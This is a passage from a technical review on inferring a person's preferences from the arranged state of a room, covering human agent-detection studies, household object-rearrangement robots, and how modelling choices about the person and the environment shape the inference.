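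These results don't show whether neatness itself makes people think of an agent or whether people reason about what could have caused it. Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, tested this with two musical staircases on which every step plays a note. A ball rolling down one would play a descending scale, while a ball rolling down the other would play a jumble of notes. A curtain then covered the stairs, five notes sounded, and 60 adults rated whether the notes came from a ball or from a cartoon character named Fred, from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred).

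| Notes that people heard | Stairs in descending order | Stairs in jumbled order |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
| Jumbled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The descending scale is equally orderly on both staircases, but people attributed it to Fred only where a rolling ball couldn't have played it. On the first staircase, jumbled notes were a better sign of Fred than the descending scale. Order didn't strengthen the attribution further, since the ascending scale, which was orderly and also impossible for the ball, scored no higher than the jumbled notes.

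People therefore discount whatever they can explain without a person, as RLSP does with the moving toy train. But to do this, they have to know how things work. Schachner and Kim tested 94 people and excluded 24 who failed to remember which steps played the highest and lowest notes, so their result holds for people who understood the staircase.

In *Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues (2021) showed 160 people pictures of one to three blocks in a cardboard box with a hole in the top, and asked whether the blocks had simply fallen in or someone had moved them afterwards. Their model drops the blocks 10,000 times in a physics simulator and measures how closely the results match the picture. Its predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.86. Participants tended to think that someone had moved the blocks when two were stacked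 far from the hole. They found a stack directly under the hole more natural if they believed the blocks were heavy, perhaps because light blocks bounce off each other more easily, but such effects were small.

This model accounts only for what gravity would do, and Lopez-Brau suggests that also accounting for what a person would do might improve it. That seems right, because improbability alone is a poor sign that a person was involved. Any exact arrangement of fallen leaves on a lawn is very improbable, but nobody concludes that the gardener placed each leaf. An observer has to compare how likely the scene would be if a person had acted with how likely it would be if no one had.

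### Crooked towers

Too much order can also suggest that an object was not made by hand, because people make small mistakes. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner cite research in which people were more likely to think that overly perfect objects were made in a factory than by hand.

Lopez-Brau's dissertation tests whether small mistakes attract attention. In two experiments with 200 people each, participants saw seven or nine block towers for three quarters of a second. They looked for either a slightly crooked tower among straight ones or a straight tower among crooked ones. In the first experiment, they found the crooked tower more reliably than the straight one (a sensitivity of 2.94 against 2.29, where 0 means guessing) and faster (0.83 seconds against 0.90). The advantage shrank when the blocks had gaps between them and no longer looked like towers.

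Lopez-Brau concludes that attention may favour traces of human involvement. The experiments don't quite establish this, because participants never had to say who or what had built the towers, and a crooked object may simply stand out among straight ones. The control condition only partly deals with that problem, because it was much harder overall, with sensitivities of about 1, which left less room for a difference.

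### Why someone did it

After working out what someone did, an observer still has to explain why. Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger found in *The Signature of All Things* (2020) that four- to six-year-olds can match a still picture of a scene with the state of mind of the person who left it. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner give the example of a dresser with some drawers open and others closed. From such a picture, children can infer whether the person was searching or just playing, and how certain that person was of where to look.

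Lopez-Brau and colleagues give a similar example of a burglary. Drawers and cabinets are open throughout the house, but only a valuable object from a closet is missing. The thieves evidently knew that the object was in the house but not where. RLSP could not infer this, because it assumes that Alice always knows the state of the world. If its features included open drawers, it might well infer that she prefers them open.

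People also use traces to judge whose idea something was. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner review two studies (Schachner and colleagues, 2018; Pesowski and colleagues, 2020) in which adults and children judged whether one builder had copied another. Two identical designs are stronger evidence of copying when the design is inefficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight in ten people would choose the shortest layout for a toy railway track, and one in fifty would add a certain pointless bend. If someone who copies always reproduces the original, copying makes a second short track 1.25 times as likely and a second track with the bend 50 times as likely.

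This matters for inferring preferences because a copied arrangement may not reflect what the copier would have chosen alone. The track also shows that people apply the effort assumption even when a design is inefficient. The builder's own goals don't easily explain such a design, so people look for another explanation.

People sometimes place objects so that others will draw a conclusion from them. A hat on a chair, for example, leads most people to look for another seat, even though it doesn't stop them from sitting down. Lopez-Brau's dissertation models this as an inference about why someone would bother to place such a weak obstacle. In one experiment, a farmer who wants to protect some pomegranates puts boulders in the way and leaves, and a hiker then decides which fruit to take. Participants' judgments depended on whether the hiker knew that the farmer had put the boulders there, and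 the model fitted them well. Of all these studies, this comes closest to the example of Alice's vase, since the hiker infers what an absent person wants left alone. It differs in that the farmer meant the boulders as a message, whereas Alice didn't leave her vase intact to tell the robot anything.

Not every judgment about a room needs such a reconstruction. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner doubt that people work out the exact actions that made a mess before concluding that the room's owner is disorganized. People also judge a room's owner by stereotypes, which Lopez-Brau and colleagues leave out of their model. They note that earlier research on bedrooms and offices distinguished the clues people use from those that are valid, a distinction their own experiments could not test.

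### Where people go wrong

People too readily attribute natural order to an agent. The classic example is the argument that living things are so well organized that someone must have designed them. One explanation is that humans have an innately oversensitive detector for agents. Schachner and Kim favor the explanation that people reason sensibly from incomplete knowledge. An observer who doesn't understand natural selection has no good alternative to a designer as an explanation, just as someone who doesn't know how the stairs work has no good alternative to Fred. If so, learning about the mechanism should weaken the error, and in their experiment it did. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* suggests that people may also find an unknown intention easier to imagine than an unknown mechanism.

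People are more likely to suspect that an agent caused an outcome when the outcome is bad. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* reports that six-month-olds treated a mechanical claw as an agent after it had blocked someone's goal, but not after it had helped. Adults also tend to blame very bad outcomes on a malevolent agent. A person who finds a broken vase may therefore be too quick to assume that someone broke it.

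People can misremember the evidence. In *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers* (2026), people looked at towers and rebuilt them from memory, and their versions were biased towards physical stability. Someone might therefore remember a precarious pile as sturdier than it was and underestimate how much care went into keeping it up.

The laboratory scenes also leave out most of what makes a real room difficult to interpret. Lopez-Brau and colleagues acknowledge that their goals were plain coloured squares. If the corners had held a desk, an exercise bike and a television, the same crumbs would have revealed something about the person's character as well as their destination. Their paper opens with a receptionist's unattended desk, which has a chewed pencil and a half-finished crossword on it. Most readers will guess that the receptionist was restless and had little to do. The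 crumb model can't make that inference because it would need an account of how anxiety affects the way people handle objects such as pencils.

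## Robots and software that read arranged homes and files

In the crumb experiments, people worked out what someone had probably done before they judged what that person wanted. Most household robots that learn from an arranged room skip the first step. They find a pattern in where things are, assume the owner likes it, and continue it. Like AverageFeatures in the tests of simulated bodies, they treat whatever is there as good. They don't need a model of the dynamics or a time horizon, and they can handle dozens of kinds of objects, far too many for the exact version of RLSP.

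They also have a different job from Alice's robot, which has to work out that a vase should stay whole. They have to choose a shelf for the jar of peanut butter they are holding.

### Finishing a half-filled cupboard

*ConSOR* (Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova, 2023) predicts where a new object belongs in a home whose owner has already put most things away. If the pantry has cereal on one shelf and pasta on another, a new box of oatmeal probably belongs with the cereal. A neural network receives a list of the objects in the scene and the container each one is in, and turns every object into a point in an abstract space. During training, it learns to put points close together if their objects share a container in the finished scene. To place a new object, the robot finds the centre of each container's points and picks the container whose centre best matches the object's point. The network gets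 its description of each object from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, so it can also place kinds of objects that were not in its training data.

Several rules can fit the same half-filled boxes, which makes it hard to infer the right one. The researchers generated about 8,000 finished scenes using four rules: grouping objects by type, by supermarket category, or by what a person can do with them, or putting one of everything in each box, as in a packed lunch. Without being told the rule, ConSOR completed between 98% and 100% of new scenes with no mistakes, compared with between 4% and 41% for GPT-3, a language model that is now long out of date.

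Those scores were so high partly because a program had arranged the boxes. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), Ramachandruni and Chernova paid online workers to arrange objects instead. The data come from 72 people, each of whom arranged six sets of household objects in the same piece of furniture, such as a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. In the resulting benchmark, PARSEC, a robot can look at five of a person's arrangements and part of the sixth, and must place the remaining objects.

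ConSOR, which uses only the unfinished scene, put 37% of objects in the right place when it had trained on the same kinds of furniture, and 31% when it hadn't. The earlier test counted a whole scene as wrong if one object was misplaced, so the drop in performance is even larger than the difference in scores. ConSOR had far less training data this time, with 432 arrangements in the whole dataset compared with 7,920 generated training scenes. Real people were also harder to predict. In a comparison of fridges, their arrangements varied more from one occasion to the next than those of two invented owners who followed fixed rules.

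### Borrowing from people with similar tastes

A robot that has seen only a few of someone's shelves can fill the gaps with what it knows about other people. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, did this with the technique that online shops use to recommend products. Their robot predicts a rating for each pair of objects, where 1 means that the owner wants them on the same shelf and 0 means that she wants them apart:

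rating = μ + b_pair + b_person + s_pair · t_person

Here μ is the average rating, b_pair is how popular the pair is overall, and b_person is how readily this person puts things together. The last term multiplies a short list of numbers describing the pair by a list describing the person's tastes. The algorithm chooses all these numbers to fit the existing ratings.

In the grocery data, μ was about 0.375. Suppose, using invented adjustments, that coffee and tea are a popular pair (+0.3), that the owner tends to spread things out (−0.1), and that her other shelves resemble those of people who keep hot drinks together (+0.2). The predicted rating is 0.775, so the coffee should probably go next to the tea. Another algorithm then divides the objects among the shelves to satisfy as many of these predictions as possible.

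The robot infers a new owner's ratings directly from how she has arranged her shelves. In one demonstration, moving the coffee from the tea shelf to the flour shelf led the system to separate the cake mix from the sugar.

Abdo and colleagues collected 37,597 ratings from 1,284 people, then asked 15 others to arrange 17 groceries on up to six shelves. Their algorithm returned items to the wrong shelf 19% of the time when the researchers had removed one item, and 41% of the time when they had removed ten. Following the average person's preferences gave error rates of 36% and 54%. In 25 runs on a real robot, which put away two objects per run, the algorithm predicted the right shelf 82% of the time.

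They also asked 15 people to do the same job for strangers. These people misplaced 7% of the objects when they had two to put away, 27% when they had four and 33% when they had ten. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the results suggest that a perfect score is out of reach because a shelf doesn't contain enough information for even a person to be sure where its owner would put everything else.

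Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, moved from choosing shelves to choosing exact positions, such as where a fork goes on a table. Their system, NeatNet, compresses a person's arrangements into a short list of numbers, the preference vector, and then tries to rebuild the arrangements from it. Because the vector is short, the network has to use it for habits that affect many objects at once. When the researchers plotted the vectors for a dining table, those of left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters.

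NeatNet was trained on 67 people and tested on eight, who rated the results for tidiness from 0 to 10. Scenes rebuilt from a person's own preference vector scored 8.76 on average, while scenes built from a neutral vector scored 3.63. When the task was to add a missing object to a table setting, NeatNet placed it an average of 2.6 cm from the correct position, compared with 10.4 cm when using the average position from other people's scenes.

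The rebuilt scenes scored slightly higher than the ones people had made themselves, which got 8.51. With only eight raters, this difference means little, but Kapelyukh and Johns plausibly suggest that people place things a bit carelessly and that NeatNet corrects the slips by drawing on how others arranged the same objects. This allows for accidents without simulating the past, but a deliberate quirk that nobody else shares looks just like a slip.

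### Asking a language model for the rule

Language models supplied much more general knowledge than a few dozen other users could. In *TidyBot* (2023), by Wu, Antonova and colleagues, a robot's owner types a few examples of where things go, such as yellow shirts in the drawer and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarises the examples as a rule, such as light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, and applies it to new items such as navy socks.

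Wu and colleagues tested this on 96 written scenarios with objects that weren't in the examples:

| What the language model had to work with | Objects in the right place |
|---|---|
| No examples, only general knowledge | 45.6% |
| Examples, without summarising them first | 78.5% |
| Examples and its own summary | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

The first row shows that general knowledge is little help in predicting how one person arranges their cupboards. In real-world trials, the robot put 85% of objects in the right place. The failures came from the cameras and the gripper, not from the language model's choice of container.

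TidyBot, however, works from examples its owner picks to explain what she wants, not from the room as it finds it, so the examples resemble the photograph of the laid table more than they resemble s_0. The scenarios also followed neat rules, while real people often keep the same thing in more than one place.

Ramachandruni and Chernova's ContextSortLM uses GPT-4 to infer a rule behind each of a person's earlier arrangements. It merges the rules into a list that can allow several places for one object, then uses the list to finish arranging the current scene. They compared it with the older methods and with the system from *APRICOT* (2024), which learns from the state of a fridge before and after its owner puts food away. APRICOT normally asks the owner about anything unclear, but it couldn't do so in this comparison.

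The newest result on PARSEC comes from *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026), by Collin and Ayub. Their system, APOLLO, trains a very small model on one person's five earlier arrangements and nothing else. If the model's two best guesses for an object are close together, APOLLO asks a language model instead. The table gives the share of objects that each method put in the right place:

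| Method | Arrangements it uses | Familiar furniture | Unfamiliar furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | Earlier and current | – | 0.61 |
| ContextSortLM | Earlier and current | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| APRICOT, without questions | Earlier and current | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| TidyBot | One earlier arrangement | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | Current | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Collaborative filtering | Earlier | 0.28 | 0.28 |
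| NeatNet | Earlier | 0.28 | – |

Methods that used both sources did best. NeatNet's low score is a little unfair, since it had only about five people per piece of furniture to learn from instead of 67. The most surprising result, which isn't in the table, is that APOLLO's small model scored 0.59 by itself, the same as ContextSortLM, even though it had no general knowledge. It apparently learned as much from five examples as GPT-4 did with the help of its training data. However, Collin and Ayub reused the GPT-4 answers from the earlier study, and today's language models might do considerably better.

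A score of 0.6 also understates how well these robots do, because an object can have more than one good place. Ramachandruni and Chernova asked 108 people to look at a stranger's earlier arrangements and say which robots had matched that person's preferences perfectly. The raters said ContextSortLM had done so in 38% to 61% of cases, depending on the type of furniture. On two of the three types, they approved of APRICOT slightly more often, although it had put fewer objects in the right place. But the raters were guessing at the owner's preferences from the same evidence as the robots, and the owner might have been stricter.

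*DegustaBot* (Newman, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to estimate from pictures how someone likes a table set. *Scene Retargeting* (2026) transfers the organisation of one furnished room to an empty room with a different floor plan.

### Things that don't belong, and reasons that don't show

Every object in a PARSEC test belongs somewhere in the furniture, but in a real kitchen the robot may be holding something the owner would rather keep elsewhere. Collin and Ayub therefore built a second benchmark, APOR, in which the right answer is sometimes to leave an object out. ContextSortLM recognised only 22% of those cases and chose the right surface for 30% of the objects that did belong. APOLLO's small model was better at recognising objects to leave out (56%) but worse at choosing surfaces (17%). The combined system scored 47% on the first task and 25% on the second.

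These numbers are weak evidence about people, because a language model invented APOR's residents and arranged their rooms. APOR mostly measures how well one model can predict another. The researchers also randomly dropped 60% of the objects the model had left unplaced, to make the test more balanced.

The paper includes a rare test of mistakes in the observed scene. When the researchers moved two of ten objects to wrong surfaces, ContextSortLM's overall score fell from 0.243 to 0.229, and the other methods' scores fell less. These small drops are reassuring, but the robots could compare the scene with five earlier arrangements that had no planted errors. A robot with a single snapshot would have had nothing to check the misplaced objects against.

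In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025), 63 participants dragged objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rated statements about their reasons. They said they cared most about what fits the space and what is easy to reach, and less about keeping related things together or following convention. Methods that mainly learn which objects go together therefore focus on a reason people rated lower. The layouts also varied widely, with two people typically agreeing on the place of only about two objects in five.

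Fashae and colleagues turned the four reasons into scores and took their weighted sum, much like Alice's reward function. One score is higher when the things a person uses often are within easy reach, which is the closest any of these household systems comes to accounting for effort. The weights came from what people said about their reasons in the questionnaires, not from the arrangements alone. With these weights, the planner put between 40% and 90% of objects where the participant had put them, but it was tried for only four participants.

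The arrangement of objects may not be enough to infer a person's preferences. One participant commented that they had put several items on the coffee table because the items didn't belong in the living room at all. A robot that saw only the finished scene would infer that the items belonged on the coffee table.

### Why most cliffs have no warning signs

Shah gives an example of what goes wrong when a learner relies on patterns without a model of how things come about. In a house with many intact vases and no broken ones, the learner could guess that vases should stay intact. But the same reasoning would lead it to stop people from putting a warning sign near a cliff, because most cliffs don't have one.

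A learner that simulates the past avoids this mistake because, in its simulation, a cliff has no sign until somebody installs one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who want signs have put them up at 5% of cliffs, and people who don't care have put them up at 0.1%. A bare cliff is then 0.95 times as probable if people want signs as if they don't care, so it is very weak evidence that they don't care. A cliff with a sign is 50 times as probable if people want signs. Five signs among 100 cliffs therefore favour the view that people want signs by more than two million to one, even though the other 95 cliffs are bare.

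A language model probably wouldn't make this mistake, because its training text covers cliffs and the purpose of the signs. General knowledge can often replace a simulation in this way. It works best where people are alike, but TidyBot's test without examples showed how quickly it becomes inadequate when one person's habits matter.

The data also don't show the role of effort. In a drag-and-drop study, lifting a cast-iron pot onto the top shelf takes as little effort as moving a teaspoon. In a real kitchen, a heavy pot on a high shelf would be strong evidence that someone wanted it there, or at least wanted it out of the way. None of the pattern-based methods would treat the pot's position as stronger evidence than the teaspoon's.

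Ramachandruni and Chernova report that an accidental placement, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, can mislead ContextSortLM. A person who thought about how the mug got there would suspect that its owner had been distracted while putting the milk away. Scene Retargeting is even more vulnerable to such accidents because it starts from a single reference room and can't check whether an odd placement was a one-off.

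These methods also cannot tell who put an object where it is. Ramachandruni and colleagues acknowledge that ConSOR has to know in advance which objects the owner has arranged and which still need to be put away. This is easy to know for a bag of new groceries but hard to know in a living room where things are lying about. APRICOT's before-and-after views help, because the objects that moved between them are the ones the owner put away, but the robot has to have been there beforehand. Collin and Ayub leave homes with several residents to future work.

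RLSP can in principle handle all of this, but only if someone supplies the dynamics and a short list of features, which nobody has done for a pantry with 93 kinds of objects. The pattern-based methods are clearly more practical for choosing a shelf, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds of the owner's time. They have hardly been tested on decisions about what a robot may break, move or throw away, where their failure to account for effort and accident would matter most.

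### Files and code

Few studies have measured how well software can infer people's wishes from the way they arrange things on their computers. The clearest result comes from *PaperRouter-Agent* (2026), which files research papers into a person's own folders. It reads the papers already in a folder instead of relying on the folder's name. In five researchers' libraries, its first choice was right 61% of the time, compared with 39% for matching names. The gain was largest for folders named after a year or a conference, because those names don't indicate the subject. The sample is very small, but the researchers had built these libraries for their own use.

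*FileGram* (2026) uses both the final state of a user's files and the sequence of actions by which the user created, read and moved them. It treats files that people write or edit themselves as much better evidence of their habits than files they downloaded, which is a simple way to separate the person's work from everything else on the disk. The activity data came from a simulator rather than real users.

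Code repositories raise the cliff problem again, since a pattern in the code may or may not be a rule. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes RepoNorm, which proposes unwritten conventions and then searches the code for counterexamples. In the software library Jinja, for example, the functions that get the first item or a random item from a list both return a special "undefined" value if the list is empty. Some other functions that take a list don't do this, so RepoNorm has to narrow the rule to fit. Counterexamples show how far a convention extends, but not whether anyone chose it or programmers just copied the nearest example.

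Many software projects write down their norms for coding agents in special files instead of leaving the agents to infer them. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular repositories, explains that human contributors learn a project's norms when others review their work, but coding agents often start without that history. Researchers still disagree about whether the files help.

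A repository's version history usually records who changed each line, when, and often why. A software agent can therefore look up much of what RLSP has to reconstruct for Alice's robot, which has no record of who put the vase on the living room floor.

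## Where the person ends and the environment begins

A software agent can look up who changed a line of code, but Alice's robot has to work out which parts of a room are her doing. The designers of RLSP settle much of this before the robot sees anything. In Shah and colleagues' formula for the probability of a history, only the policy depends on the reward weights θ, so something can count as evidence of Alice's preferences only if the designers describe it as her choice rather than as a rule of the environment.

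In the experiment with the toy train, the designers modeled the train's movement as part of the environment's dynamics, so its position gave no information about Alice. Suppose they had instead modeled the train as something Alice drives, and that at each of three steps she either moves it one stop forward or leaves it where it is. The robot finds it three stops from where it began. Only one of the eight possible histories ends there, so the train would end up at that stop one time in eight if Alice had no preference, and 74% of the time if she gave the stop a weight of 3. From the same observation of the room, the learner would now conclude that she likes the train to be there, and the robot might try to keep it there.

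### Dust, a cleaner and an unsteady walker

Shah gives the example of a learner that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles. It infers that Alice wants her vase to be dusty.

The three-step example shows how much this mistake can distort the inference. Suppose that at each step Alice either wipes the vase or leaves it alone, and the robot finds it dusty. If the robot's model leaves out settling dust, a wiped vase stays clean for good, so the vase must have been dusty all along and Alice must have passed up three chances to clean it. The calculation is the same as for the intact vase, with the labels changed. The dusty vase is about 4.4 times as probable if Alice likes dust (a weight of +1) as if she doesn't care, and about 440 times as probable after ten steps. If the model correctly lets dust return within a step, only her last decision matters, and the ratio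 is about 1.5 however long she has lived there.

If the learner also believes that the vase started out clean, no history can explain the dust. The formula then gives a probability of zero for every θ, so the designers can at least see that their model is missing something.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a related result for IRL in general. Nearly all the usual models of behaviour are sensitive to errors in the dynamics, so a learner needs the correct dynamics to guarantee that its inferred reward is right. The paper suggests that a small error in the dynamics will usually lead to a similar reward. This is less reassuring when a learner simulates months of the past, because it repeats the error at every step.

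Physics tells the designers where to put the dust, but it doesn't tell them where to put a cleaner who comes every Monday. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kitchen is clean on Tuesday morning with probability 0.95 if Alice cares about a clean kitchen and 0.9 if she doesn't. The designers have at least three options:

- They can put the cleaner in the dynamics, as a rule that kitchens become clean on Mondays. The clean kitchen is then only 1.06 times as probable if Alice cares, so the robot learns almost nothing.
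- They can leave the cleaner out. The learner then assumes that a careless Alice would have a clean kitchen only 20% of the time, and the ratio rises to 4.75.
- They can treat hiring the cleaner as one of Alice's actions. If people who care about clean kitchens are three times as likely to hire someone, the ratio is about 3.2.

Of the three options, only leaving the cleaner out is a factual mistake. The other two describe the household correctly but differ on whether paying someone to clean is part of what Alice did or part of her environment. Treating it as her action seems more sensible for the kitchen as a whole. But the cleaner also folds the towels in thirds, and a learner that attributes to Alice everything she paid for may infer that she cares how they are folded, even though she may never have noticed.

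The boundary between person and environment can even fall within Alice herself. Suppose she passes the vase once and the robot finds it broken. If all her mistakes are attributed to her policy, the vase is about 75 times as likely to break if she is indifferent as if she cares a great deal (a weight of −5). Now suppose she is unsteady on her feet, and the dynamics include a one-in-four chance that she ends up on the route she didn't choose. The ratio falls to about 1.7, because even a very careful Alice would often break the vase. A designer could defend either description, since her legs are part of her but she doesn't want to stumble.

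Jiang (2019) argues in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that value functions in reinforcement learning are not uniquely defined, because researchers can often treat the same processing step as part of the agent or the environment, and the values change with that choice. This is mostly a theoretical problem for someone training a game-playing program, but it matters more for someone inferring preferences, because RLSP's forecast of Alice's behaviour depends on those values.

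### Facts about the room and judgments about what matters

RLSP needs seven assumptions to infer a particular person's wishes from the state of a room. Most concern facts that the robot could in principle find out, although the evidence may be gone.

| Assumption | How it could be wrong | Fact or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| One person acted | A flatmate filled the shelf | Fact, but whose wishes count is a judgment |
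| She acted for T steps | The house stood empty for half that time | Fact |
| She had a certain set of actions | She can't reach the top shelf | Fact |
| The environment follows certain dynamics | Dust settles by itself | Fact |
| The start state came from a certain distribution | The previous tenant left the vase | Fact, though often impossible to recover |
| Certain features matter | Nobody included wine bottles | Disputed |
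| She chose almost rationally | She acted out of habit | Partly a judgment |

Shah argues that the dynamics are empirical and don't depend on anyone's values, but he is unsure whether the same is true of features. Some ways of describing the world seem so natural that any capable AI system might arrive at them, but they may seem natural only because people use them.

The question is hard because choosing what to measure takes judgment, even when every measurement is accurate. For example, a camera could count the broken vases in a room or the separate pieces of pottery. Both counts change when a vase breaks, but the second also changes when Alice buys a mug, so a learner that used it might infer that she objects to new mugs.

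Shah hoped to learn more by having a system find its own features without human labels. The later Deep RLSP experiments don't help much, since Lindner and Shah kept the hand-made features for the rooms with vases. Today's language models certainly have a concept of a broken vase, but they learned it from human writing, so their success fits either explanation.

Assuming that one person acted also involves a judgment about whose preferences the robot should serve. Suppose the last person in the house was a burglar, and the robot knows exactly when he came, what he could do and how drawers work. RLSP might correctly infer from the state of the house that he wanted jewellery, but it would still be a bad idea for the robot to look for more.

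Shah guesses that small errors in the dynamics, the features or the set of actions harm RLSP more than they harm IRL from many recordings. This seems likely, because a recording shows who acted, when, and what they did, while RLSP relies on its assumptions for that information.

### When the vase suggests that nobody was home

The assumption that Alice acted for T steps looks harmless, but a good deal depends on it. Take the three-step vase again, and suppose that a weight of 0 and a weight of −1 on "broken" are equally likely at first. An intact vase has a probability of 0.125 under the first and 0.544 under the second. If Alice was certainly there, finding the vase intact raises the probability that she cares to

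0.544 / (0.544 + 0.125) ≈ 0.81

Now suppose there is an even chance that nobody was in the room at all. An empty room leaves the vase intact with probability 1, whatever Alice wants. After the robot sees the intact vase, the four possibilities have these probabilities:

| | Alice wants it whole | Alice doesn't care |
|---|---|---|
| She was there | 20.4% | 4.7% |
| Nobody was there | 37.5% | 37.5% |

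The probability that Alice cares is now only about 0.58. The probability that nobody was there has risen from 0.5 to about 0.75, so the robot has learned more about whether anyone was there than about what Alice wants.

A longer horizon barely helps if the room may have been empty. If Alice was certainly there for ten steps, an intact vase makes it more than 99% likely that she cares about it, but the probability is only 59% if there is an even chance that the room was empty throughout. With those starting odds it can never exceed two thirds, because an empty room always leaves the vase intact. A vase's survival for months therefore shows that people care about it only if we know that people were walking past it.

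Evidence unrelated to the vase can show whether Alice was there. Suppose the floor has scuff marks, which appear 60% of the time if she was there and 20% of the time otherwise. The probability that she cares about the vase then rises from 0.58 to 0.66. A half-finished cup of tea that only she could have left would bring it back to 0.81.

RLSP always assumes that Alice has been acting. Its designers could represent her absence by adding a state in which she is away from home, but they would have to supply that state's probability themselves. Absence can matter even in a house where someone obviously lives, because the house may have a spare room or a garage shelf that nobody has touched for years. The robot shouldn't assume that things there are intact because Alice was careful with them.

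### Who decides what Alice could have chosen

Jeon and colleagues instead treat the state of the room as Alice's implicit choice from a set of possible states. The designers still have to separate the person from the environment, but they do it when they decide which states belong in the set. The learner can treat the train's position as Alice's choice only if the set includes states with the train elsewhere, which then count as options she turned down.

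Jeon and colleagues say that the set can contain all possible states. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) narrows it to the states that the person could have reached in T steps. This is a clear improvement, because the learner no longer infers that Alice didn't want a state when she simply couldn't reach it. But it again requires most of the information that RLSP needs, since finding the states she could have reached requires knowing the dynamics, the start state, her available actions and the horizon.

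Alice may never have thought of some states she could have reached. Suppose, with invented numbers and β = 1, that a careful Alice values an intact vase on the floor at 0 and a broken one at −2. If those are the only options, the intact vase on the floor is about 1.8 times as probable if she is careful as if she is indifferent. If she could also put the vase on a high shelf, which a careful Alice would value at +2, the intact vase on the floor is about 2.8 times as probable if she is indifferent as if she is careful. The learner then infers that she doesn't care, because she could have moved the vase to safety. If she never thought of the shelf, the first inference was better.

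Freedman and colleagues give a similar example from a supermarket. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two packets infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

They also measured the effect of such errors, using demonstrations in small gridworlds rather than states of a room. They gave the simulated person and the robot different sets of options and checked how much worse the robot performed. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, because the robot's beliefs often didn't change enough to alter its plan. The worst losses came when the two sets only partly overlapped and the best option was in the robot's set but not the person's. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set according to her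 true reward, so the robot infers the opposite of what she wants.

In one of their examples, the person considers only routes that end at a goal, because people usually understand a goal as something to be reached. The robot's model of her options also includes a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. Her best route crosses some lava, so the robot infers a badly wrong reward, as if she had rejected the safer route.

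Freedman and colleagues prove that some errors about which options a person considered cancel out on average. Suppose she would choose the same thing from either of two sets of options, A and B. If the robot is as likely to assume A when she chose from B as to assume B when she chose from A, every harmful error has an equally helpful counterpart. But a robot that lists everything physically possible in Alice's house will nearly always include options she never thought of, and will seldom leave out one she did. Its errors will mostly go in one direction, so they are unlikely to cancel.

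### Looking for agents instead of assuming them

Some researchers have tried to detect agents from evidence instead of naming them in advance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of how an object moves around a gridworld. It might be a device, which reacts to whatever is in front of it according to fixed rules, or an agent, which is trying to reach one of four balloons. They start with equal odds and use Bayes' rule:

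P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

The odds were more than 200 million to one that an object that ran in circles for 25 steps was a device, and more than 900 to one that an object that went straight to a balloon was an agent. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because the route was difficult and a set of simple reactions explained its path even less well than a goal did. An object that followed the walls was classified as a device, although an observer might say that it wanted to avoid them.

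A robot would need to make much the same comparison to tell Alice from the toy train. But Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already picked out the system and recorded what it sensed and did at each step. In a room, the robot sees only the results and doesn't know how many systems were involved. The answer also depends on how plausible the observer found each explanation beforehand.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a different test, defining agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plug, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right would start going left if it learned that the cheese had been moved there. Their algorithm uses the results of such experiments to work out which variables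 in a system are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

A thermostat on its own fails the test, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. If we count its designers as part of the system, it passes, because they would have built the thermostat differently for such a heater. Kenton and colleagues think it is often right to include the process that created a system when looking for goals. This supports counting the cleaner's work as partly Alice's, since she would presumably have hired someone else if this cleaner had made the kitchen dirtier.

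The algorithm's output also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model omits a decision, the algorithm labels whatever that decision directly affects as a decision instead. In a model of the house without Alice, it might label the vase's position as the vase's own decision. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises a related kind of arbitrariness. The algorithm can find an agent in one model and none in another that is essentially the same, because only one includes extra variables for the rules behind each event. The paper instead measures degrees of goal-directedness in ordinary causal models.

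The algorithm also wrongly assigns all decisions to one agent when a person and a robot helper share a goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this error and hope to fix it. Alice's robot could make a similar mistake after a month in her house, when part of what it sees is its own work. If it has no record of lining up the shoes by the door, it could treat their arrangement as evidence that Alice likes them that way, and become more confident each time it tidies them.

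The closest of these attempts to reading a single snapshot comes from moral philosophy. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wants to define the preferences of everything in a simple physical world without saying beforehand which parts are agents. The world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that change according to fixed rules. For any pattern of cells at one moment, he asks which goal u it serves:

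P(u | pattern) ∝ P(pattern | u) × P(u)

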